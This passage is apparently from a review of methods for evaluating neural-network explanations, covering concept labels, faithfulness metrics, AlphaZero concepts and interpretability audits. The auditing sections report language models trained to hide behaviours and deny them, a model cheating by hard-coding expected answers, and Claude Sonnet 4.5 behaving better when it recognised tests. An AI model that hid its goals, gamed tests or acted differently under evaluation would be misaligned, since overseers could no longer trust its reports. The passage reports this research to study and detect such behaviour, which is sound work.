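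Their last experiment tested how many concepts people can handle. The 125 online participants saw either example images or explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Those given concepts ticked the ones they saw in a photograph, and the explanation converted the ticks into a score for each of four scenes. With 8 concepts, participants spotted 71.7% of the concepts present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. With 32, they spotted 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. The highest-scoring scene matched the model's output 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32, while participants who saw only example images guessed the output 60.0% of the time. The experimenters chose photographs for which correct ticks would always lead to the model's answer, so every mismatch in the concept groups came from people misjudging whether a concept was present.

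Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32. Accuracy hardly changed over that range and they did not test it beyond 32, so 32 is only an approximate limit. Even so, explanations that draw on a vocabulary of 1,197 concepts can be impossible to follow even if every word is familiar.

### Concepts that are not in the picture

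If a model's last step is linear, each unit's contribution can be calculated exactly, by multiplying its activation by its weight. In their longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues explained single predictions by listing the labels of the units that contributed most. For one photograph classified as gardening, the labels were person, arm, plate and potted plant. The calculation shows that those units contributed, but someone still has to check whether the photograph shows a plate.

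Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ran this kind of check on a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. To build one, developers take a trained network, find a direction in its activations for each human concept, and add a linear layer that classifies images only from how strongly each concept registers. They tested it on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, labelled for 112 concepts such as throat colour and beak shape. In correctly classified photographs, the concept that contributed most to the classification was present only 55.4% of the time. For example, the concept that contributed most for an American redstart, which has a black throat, was "white throat".

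When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts only by how strongly they registered, without using the weights, the top concept was present 85.4% of the time. A metric that measures only whether strongly registering concepts are present would therefore have missed most of the problem. Some cases where an absent concept ranks high may be harmless, because a linear layer can count a concept's absence as evidence for a class.

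The location results are harder to excuse. Aysel and colleagues made a heat map for each concept and checked whether its brightest twelfth contained the centre of the right body part. For the top concept it did so 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a region of that size placed at random. Even the brightest half of the map missed the body part in 41% of cases. The map for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the whole bird.

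Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, which is about right. If a bird's throat is black, "white throat" is the wrong name for what the classifier responded to, but a white throat doesn't confirm the name, because the classifier may have responded to something else that white-throated birds share.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

A different test needs no human labels. In 2026, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone who had only the explanation could work out the model's output. They studied methods that discover concepts automatically and give each one an importance for each class. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the model's score for class $i$ as

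$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}(h),$$

where $c_{i,k}(h)$ is how strongly the $k$-th concept for that class is present in the activations $h$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. Kumar and Ahuja convert the scores into probabilities $\hat{q}_i$ and compare these with the model's own probabilities $q_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i |q_i-\hat{q}_i|\Big].$$

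The error is the share of probability that the explanation puts on the wrong classes, from 0 to 1. A second version measures the average error in the raw scores.

The formula can be this simple because Kumar and Ahuja study only a model's final layer, which is linear. The layer's own weights therefore give a perfect explanation, which they can use to test the metric. The error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 when they replaced the importances with random numbers, and 0.883 when they made the concepts random too. An older measure ignores the importances, so the explanation with random importances got a perfect score. Another measure uses a small network, with a million parameters, trained to turn concepts into outputs. In one version, this network reproduced the model's top class 97.6% of the time from random concepts and 9.0% of the time from the perfect explanation.

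Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven existing methods on a classifier of everyday objects, allowing five concepts per class:

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |

ICE almost always picks the same class as the model, but 63% of its probability would have to move to other classes to match the model's probabilities. Even for the SAE, about a fifth would have to move. On a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, the SAE's explanation was off by 3.67 years on average.

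The test is somewhat harsh. Most of these methods find concepts separately for each class, using only images of that class, so they were not designed to predict how the model scores images of other classes. SURF also cannot handle earlier layers, where the path from concepts to output is not linear and explanations would be most useful, and it does not measure whether people understand the concepts. But an explanation that claims to account for an output should allow someone to recover that output, and none of the seven methods came close to recovering it exactly.

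Kumar and Ahuja avoid tests that switch concepts off, because setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it and may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, where its behaviour is little evidence of how it normally works. The same objection applies to the ski-resort experiment. However, removing 492 units must disturb the network more than removing 20, and it did much less harm to the recognition of ski resorts, so disturbance alone is a poor explanation for the collapse in recognition when the 20 were removed.

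### Concepts that people lack

For image classifiers, the evidence of non-human concepts is mostly indirect. Adding noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, so the classifier must be sensitive to something that people are not. Freiesleben cites 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues, who concluded that some of these patterns are reliable clues, not errors. For example, the fine texture of a sweater may predict "sweater" well in new photographs, though people go by its shape. Freiesleben speculates that useful concepts of this kind outnumber human ones.

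DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts. A score based on agreement with those concepts would have been encouraging, but it would not have shown what else AlphaZero had learned.

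Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the rest. Before it moves, AlphaZero compares possible continuations. Schut and colleagues looked for directions $v$ in activation space, with few non-zero entries, that separate the continuation it chose from a worse one:

$$v^{\top}z_t^{+} \geq v^{\top}z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

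where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations along the chosen and the worse continuation. Some directions instead mark something that AlphaZero avoids, and for these the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidates in two stages. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had not yet learned the concept, on positions that exemplify it, and checked whether this version chose better moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether each remaining concept was new by trying to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better fit, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

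Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square, which made a later queen sacrifice work.

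All four grandmasters improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. With four people and no comparison group, the study is only a proof of concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves.

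Suppose someone had scored these directions in AlphaZero against a list of named chess concepts before the grandmasters' lessons. Schut and colleagues found that one direction was related to "space" and "recapture", so a method that always picks the best match might have given it one of those names. A method with a strict cut-off would have left it unnamed and counted it as uninterpretable. That low score would have reflected the vocabulary of chess players. After the lessons, the grandmasters could apply some of the concepts, but AlphaZero had not changed, and its score would have changed only when somebody added a new entry to the list.

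The case is weaker against metrics that accept free descriptions. Schut and colleagues describe some of the ideas in ordinary chess terms, such as provoking a weakness, though they warn that their descriptions may not capture the whole concept. Their study also shows more about what people lack than about what AlphaZero uses, since neither filter tests whether AlphaZero plays differently when a direction is removed.

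### Should explanations be plausible?

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, argue that nobody should judge explanation methods by plausibility, which they take to include an explanation's overlap (IoU) with regions that people have marked. If developers reward plausibility without checking faithfulness, they may get convincing explanations that have nothing to do with the model's decision. If an explanation is already faithful and clearly expressed, making it more plausible adds no information about the model. It can become more plausible and stay faithful only if developers make the model itself reason more like a person, which may make the model less accurate.

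Jin and colleagues also argue that optimising explanations for plausibility damages trust. People expect a sound decision to come with a sensible explanation. A method optimised for plausibility gives sensible explanations for wrong decisions too, so users either trust the model too much or notice the mismatch and stop trusting it altogether. They would instead reward methods whose explanations look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. Agreement with human annotations would still help measure this, but high agreement would no longer be the goal.

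This argument is stronger against heat maps than against labels for units, since human annotations can at least test when a unit is active.

The obvious reply is that an explanation has to be understandable to explain anything. Kumar and Ahuja's perfect explanation illustrates the problem, because it is just the final layer's weights. They accept the point and keep their formula simple because it stands for the calculation a person would have to do in their head. The *Week 10* course notes from the lab of David Bau, who led the work on Network Dissection, recommend aiming for explanations that are both faithful and plausible, but putting faithfulness first if forced to choose.

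Jin and colleagues accept that explanations must be understandable, but deny that this requires familiar content. They write that an explanation should use human "language" but not necessarily human "words". In one of their earlier studies, neurosurgeons preferred heat maps that missed part of what mattered over maps that also highlighted unexpected regions, because they could not make sense of the extra regions. Jin and colleagues propose keeping such regions and having the explanation state what they show and how that bears on the diagnosis.

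The grandmasters' experience supports this answer, since they learned to use ideas they had found unnatural. But each grandmaster had to work through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles to learn three or four concepts, and an SAE can have millions of features. For most of those features, a match with something people already know may be the only explanation anyone has time to read. That is a good reason to look for such matches, but it does not make those explanations more likely to be true.

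## The case for judging explanations by whether they help with a task

Some researchers think a metric deserves trust only if a high score predicts success at something people need to do, such as anticipating how a model will behave or finding out what is wrong with it. Their reason is that an explanation can use familiar labels that are quick to read, and accurately recover the model's output, without making people any better at their jobs.

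*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. The map adds nothing if the radiologist had already found the lesion and the map does not help with the diagnosis or the next step. Another explanation might correctly identify the smallest change that would have reversed a decision about someone, but be useless to them because the change is to their age, which they cannot change.

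### Metrics as hypotheses

Doshi-Velez and Kim already wanted researchers to validate automatic proxies through experiments with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a more specific version, which they call "task-grounded objective evaluation". Researchers would choose a task and its users, such as engineers looking for a bug, and define success. They would measure how much different explanations improve the users' performance, then check whether an automatic metric gives higher scores to the explanations that helped more. If so, the metric can replace some later human tests of that task. Many papers treat properties such as sparsity and stability as good in themselves, but under this approach they are hypotheses about what helps, and researchers have to test them again for each new task.

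Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want a universal benchmark, because models, data, users and goals differ between fields. A regulator may need explanations that stay the same when the input changes slightly, while an engineer who is debugging may care more about speed. A ranking that averaged over both needs could be wrong for both users. They also limit their criticism to methods presented as useful to somebody, and exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding.

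Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research has no signal of progress comparable to the rising accuracy that deep learning researchers could see on shared benchmarks. This is their reply to the expectation that good evaluation will emerge by itself as methods improve, on the grounds that deep learning succeeded before anyone had much theory of it.

Explanations have to be judged by how well people perform a task with them, because people's opinions of explanations can be badly misleading. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw explanations for four predictions about the same photograph, with the class names hidden, and had to pick the correct prediction. In one such test they were right only 40%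 of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Automatic metrics may not even predict people's opinions of explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares standard metrics with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change for the output to change. The correlations were mostly small and varied between datasets, and combining several metrics hardly helped.

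Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Only 35.3% had used quantitative metrics to evaluate their explanations, and 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that they matter for real work. This is plausible, but respondents also tended to choose explanation methods because they were popular or easy to implement, so convenience may be as much of the reason. About three quarters said the explanations had helped at least moderately, but the HIVE results give reason to distrust such self-reports.

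### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few papers on explainable AI report testing explanations with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 also used a phrase that suggested human evaluation. They read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported a human study. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

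The calculation treats the other 18,001 papers as having no human study because their titles and abstracts lacked certain phrases, but nobody read those papers. To be included in the 253, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "feedback", "interview" or a form of "evaluate" or "validate". "Study" was not on the list, so the search could easily miss an abstract that reports "a user study with 40 participants".

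The denominator is also very broad, since it includes any paper whose title or abstract contains "XAI", or has a word like "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". A paper that uses an existing method to check a medical classifier would count, and so would one about transparency policy. But many papers about SAEs or circuits would not, because their abstracts need not contain any of these phrases. The 0.7% is therefore a lower bound for a mixed collection of papers, and a poor estimate of how often researchers who claim to make models understandable test that claim.

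Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Counts from narrower collections are somewhat higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 11% included user studies, 56% tested faithfulness and 77% introduced new methods. These figures are approximate, since the model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers. An earlier review of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found tests with users in one in five. For papers at leading conferences, 10–20% is thus a better estimate than 0.7%, though it still means that most include no test with people.

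Many human studies also do not test whether an explanation is useful. Suh and colleagues report that many of the 128 papers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

### Proxy tasks

Researchers who study the internals of language models came to a similar view after their own disappointments. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would instead judge its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track progress towards a goal nobody can test directly yet, such as catching a future model that schemes against its developers. The team chooses a task by asking whether success at it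 would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

They describe their research on SAEs as a cautionary case. For much of 2024, they judged an SAE by how well it rebuilt a model's activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, and an SAE with no error would be very valuable, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a slightly better SAE would let anyone do.

The team learned more from tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this prediction was mostly wrong. SAEs were more useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal. The team made SAEs a lower priority as a result, and doubts that it could have reached this conclusion confidently from reconstruction scores.

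Nanda and colleagues' main example of success comes from Anthropic. In existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, but it was good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They were able to show that the original result was misleading without a complete account of the model.

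A proxy task can also test understanding itself. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to find it. Interpretability tools are then judged by how much they help the second group succeed.

### Finding hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the auditing game into a benchmark with 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

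Sheshadri and colleagues started from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so they trained the models not to. In the milder version of this training, they used conversations from which a language model had removed the confessions. In the stronger version, they also penalised the original confessions. Combining the two ways of implanting a behaviour with the two ways of suppressing confessions gave four models for each behaviour.

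The auditor is itself an AI agent, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It talks to the target model and then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, in addition to ordinary chat:

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a batch of raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
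| Chat, plus a batch of messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a batch of replies whose first words are fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the text the model produces. A helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the responses at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

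White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped only with some models. On document-trained models with the milder training against confessions, success rose from 40.2% with chat to an average of 46.9% with the five white-box tools. With the stronger training, the white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the best white-box tools. SAEs did little on average, but with one the agent detected a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 with chat.

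Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, in two ways. They gave the tool's output to a language model and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and they had a judge who knew the behaviour look for strong evidence of it in the output. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent. The tests used the same models and hidden behaviours as the audits, yet they did not reliably predict which tools would help. This is a warning for designers of interpretability metrics, since most metrics are much further from any real use.

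They found several reasons for the gap. The agent often ignored a good tool. It never used text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. Other tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but did not understand it. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

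A task score therefore measures a tool together with its user. Much stronger agents than Haiku 4.5 are now available, and they may need less help to use the same evidence, so the ranking of the tools could change even if the tools stay the same.

### Predicting what a model will do

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had implanted. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 27B was asked to describe a short program, and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of numbers that a function returns. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

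The agent investigated more than a thousand of Gemma's behaviours in this way. From the results, Karvonen and colleagues built 1,294 claims, each stating that a particular edit to the prompt would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15, and they left out edits with effects in between. The correct answers therefore come from experiments and don't depend on whether anyone finds an explanation of the behaviour convincing.

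A second agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition, it has only the conversation. In the other conditions, it can also consult one tool up to five times. The score is the AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A tool's uplift is

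$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{with tool}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{conversation only}}.$$

The subtraction is essential. A predictor with an SAE scored 0.812, which sounds like a success for the SAE until one learns that the same predictor scored 0.814 without it. The full results for Gemma cover three predictors and three tools, including natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which write a description of an activation:

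| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried allowing more consultations and more output per consultation, and had another model spend a night optimising the prompts and settings, but the tools still didn't help. They got the same result with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on NLAs, so they are unlikely to have chosen the test because their tools would fail it.

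The tools changed the predictions but did not reliably improve them. In one example, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a famous streamer rather than copied the default, and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had found that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

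The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found only three for which the predictor had read an NLA description stating that the edited part caused the behaviour. The cause may be missing from the activations, or current tools may fail to extract it.

The task is artificial, since anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues defend it as a stand-in for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. They also exclude tools that change activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment, so their result is not evidence against steering.

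### Implanted and natural behaviours

The same kinds of tools did help in earlier auditing games and in part of AuditBench. The most likely reason for the difference is that implanting a behaviour leaves traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this kind of training, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. The average change in activations was enough to reveal the subject of the training. An agent with this information did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model at identifying the general aim of the training, and more than 30 times as well at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace.

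*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied how much the training method affects how easily the tools reveal a quirk. The researchers used several methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to find. How easily the tools revealed a quirk still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed examples of them into data from the model's original training, and usually much harder when a model had learned them by imitating another model. Most other patterns did not hold across quirks, tools and types of model.

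Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools pick up oddities in implanted models. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, the word may be active inside it while appearing nowhere in the conversation, and an auditor can look for this. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the conversation, like the parameter names "max" and "min", so it doesn't look out of place.

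Success on implanted behaviours is thus weak evidence that a tool would find a fault that developed by accident. Still, nobody knows which training method best imitates natural faults, and the models in Szablewski and colleagues' study have only about a billion parameters. Nanda and colleagues praise auditing games but hold research on specially built models to a higher standard, because results on them may not carry over to natural faults. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by using natural behaviours, but only ones with a clear cause that an edit to the prompt can isolate. The most worrying faults may not have such a cause.

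### Explanations that help without being true

A test of usefulness would pass Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation-mark system, whose explanations were all false. AuditBench has a milder version of this problem because its best tools don't explain the model's internals. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a critique of Nanda and colleagues' approach, distinguishes between scoring methods on how well they help researchers understand a model and scoring them on how much they improve a chosen result. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and if researchers keep only the methods that beat simple prompting, they may abandon some that teach them something true about models but do not yet beat it on any task.

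The risk that a false explanation will pass depends on the task. A false explanation can easily make people more confident, and may sometimes lead them to the right decision. It is much less likely to correctly predict the effects of many different edits, especially when some of them should have no effect. Nanda and colleagues allow for this by accepting any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task when a project aims to understand something. Passing such a test still confirms an explanation only as an account of behaviour, which is all Karvonen and colleagues mean by "explanation".

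### Who picks the task

The designer still influences the result when a task replaces a metric. Sheshadri and colleagues would have reported that white-box tools help if they had tested only document-trained models with the milder training against confessions, and that the tools do harm if they had used only the stronger training. They published results for all four combinations and recommend that others also test on several, but a developer promoting a tool could report just one without saying anything false.

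Even a well-chosen task can become a poor measure as people optimise for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such lies but miss a model that deceives strategically. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could diverge from the real goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports their approach but objects that they do not explain how to recognise when a task has stopped tracking the goal.

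People who agree that usefulness is the right standard can also disagree about which use counts. A common defence of tools like NLAs is that they suggest hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues' test instead rewards telling true hypotheses from false ones, because they argue that suggesting hypotheses is the easy part. When they described four puzzling behaviours to older Claude models, the models' first three guesses included the cause an NLA had found at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and an NLA developer could reasonably prefer a task in which the tool searches thousands of conversations for something odd.

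Outsiders can challenge the choice of a task more easily than the choice of a formula. A radiologist can judge whether an experiment resembles reading mammograms, but not whether 0.04 is the right cut-off for IoU. Moshkovitz and colleagues would require every evaluation to state its task, its users and what counts as success, which would give the radiologist something to object to. But they reject a universal benchmark, so a method's developers could still choose the task on which it does best, unless somebody else sets the tasks.

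## Whether metrics detect wrong explanations

Developers would have less room to choose a flattering task or formula if outsiders could test the metric itself. The natural test is whether right explanations score higher than wrong ones, but for a real model nobody knows the right explanation. Researchers can get around this by deliberately making an explanation worse and checking that its score drops, which works even if nobody knows how good the explanation was. They can also build a case in which they know the right explanation.

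### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) test metrics by corrupting the labels of units. They first write every evaluation as a comparison of two lists of numbers. The activation vector $a$ gives the unit's activation on each test input. The concept vector $c$ gives the probability that the concept is present in each input, according to human raters, a labelled dataset or another model. A metric is a function $s(a,c)$. Metrics as different as Network Dissection's IoU, OpenAI's simulation score and crowd workers' ratings all fit this form. The framework, NeuronEval, covers 18 metrics, including those from 19 earlier studies.

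Their example is a unit that is active only on pets. The test set has six photographs, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit is active on three of them. If $A$ is the set of photographs that activate the unit and $C$ is the set that a label fits, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}.$$

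| Label | Photographs it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as the correct label, "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores "pet" higher than every other label.

Most studies with crowd workers measure recall, though they usually don't call it that. They show raters the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. The result is the share of activating images that contain the concept, which is $|A \cap C|/|A|$. Raters don't see the images outside $A$, so they can't notice that "animal" also fits a bear that leaves the unit inactive. A broader label can therefore never score lower on such a test. The human check in the original Network Dissection paper had this flaw,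 so the rates at which raters accepted its labels are poor evidence that the labels were specific enough. Recall is popular partly because raters need to look at only a few images per unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two general tests. In the missing-labels test, they delete each positive entry of $c$ with probability one half, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they keep all the positive entries and add about as many false ones at random, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score. They rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and count only drops of more than 0.001. A metric passes if its score drops for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

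These are some of the results for real units:

| Metric | Score drops when labels are missing | Score drops with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, half top-activating inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Two others gave inconclusive results. Some of the five are closely related. F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, and correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's average.

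Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 photographs and its label fits those 100 and no others. If an experimenter adds the label to 100 random photographs, half the labeled photographs are now labeled wrongly. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, the share of photographs on which the unit and the label agree, falls only from 100% to 99.9%, because they still agree on nearly all the photographs without the concept. In simulations with concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test. But many researchers now use these metrics on SAE features, where the failures do occur because training pushes the features to be active rarely.

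The way researchers choose test inputs can also make a good metric unreliable. OpenAI computed its simulation score, a correlation, on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Correlation fails the extra-labels test on such mixtures because oversampling the top inputs makes it behave more like recall. This would explain why Huang and colleagues found that descriptions with very high simulation scores could still have low F1 scores. Researchers can fix this by correcting the score for how often each kind of input was oversampled.

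### What passing shows

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, neither test detects a weakness in cosine similarity, one of the five metrics that passed. Its value changes if somebody adds the same constant to all of a unit's activations, although the unit still distinguishes the same inputs equally well.

No metric of the form $s(a,c)$ can distinguish two concepts that have the same concept vector. If every photograph of a dog in the test set also shows grass, and no other photograph does, then "dog" and "grass" have the same vector and must get the same score. The framework also leaves out a unit's effect on the output, which Oikarinen and colleagues call possibly its most significant limitation.

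Oikarinen and colleagues also checked the metrics on units with known labels. Developers train each unit in the last layer of a classifier to respond to one category, so its correct label is the name of that category. The researchers scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives almost 0. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU and F1 both 0.81, and recall 0.67. Precision averaged 0.80, almost the same as IoU, even though it fails the missing-labels test badly. Passing the tests is therefore only a rough guide to how well a metric identifies the right label.

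### Finding fault with one's own metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues also classify five of their own earlier papers, each with Oikarinen or Weng as an author, and four of the five used no metric that passes. CLIP-Dissect (2023), a widely used method for labelling units, relied on a recall-like human study and on one of the two inconclusive metrics. Two others used human studies of the same kind. The fourth used both precision and a recall-like study, which is better because together they can expose labels that are too narrow or too broad. The fifth, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), used correlation over all inputs, which passes.

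The group then tried to fix the human studies. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls the earlier kind of study flawed, citing two of the group's own, and replaces recall with correlation. Measuring correlation directly would require raters to check every image in the dataset, at about \$600 per label. The researchers instead show raters the images that affect the estimate most, correct for this uneven selection, and combine the ratings in a way that allows for raters' mistakes (about 13% of answers were wrong). This cut the estimated cost of their whole study from \$108,000 to \$720.

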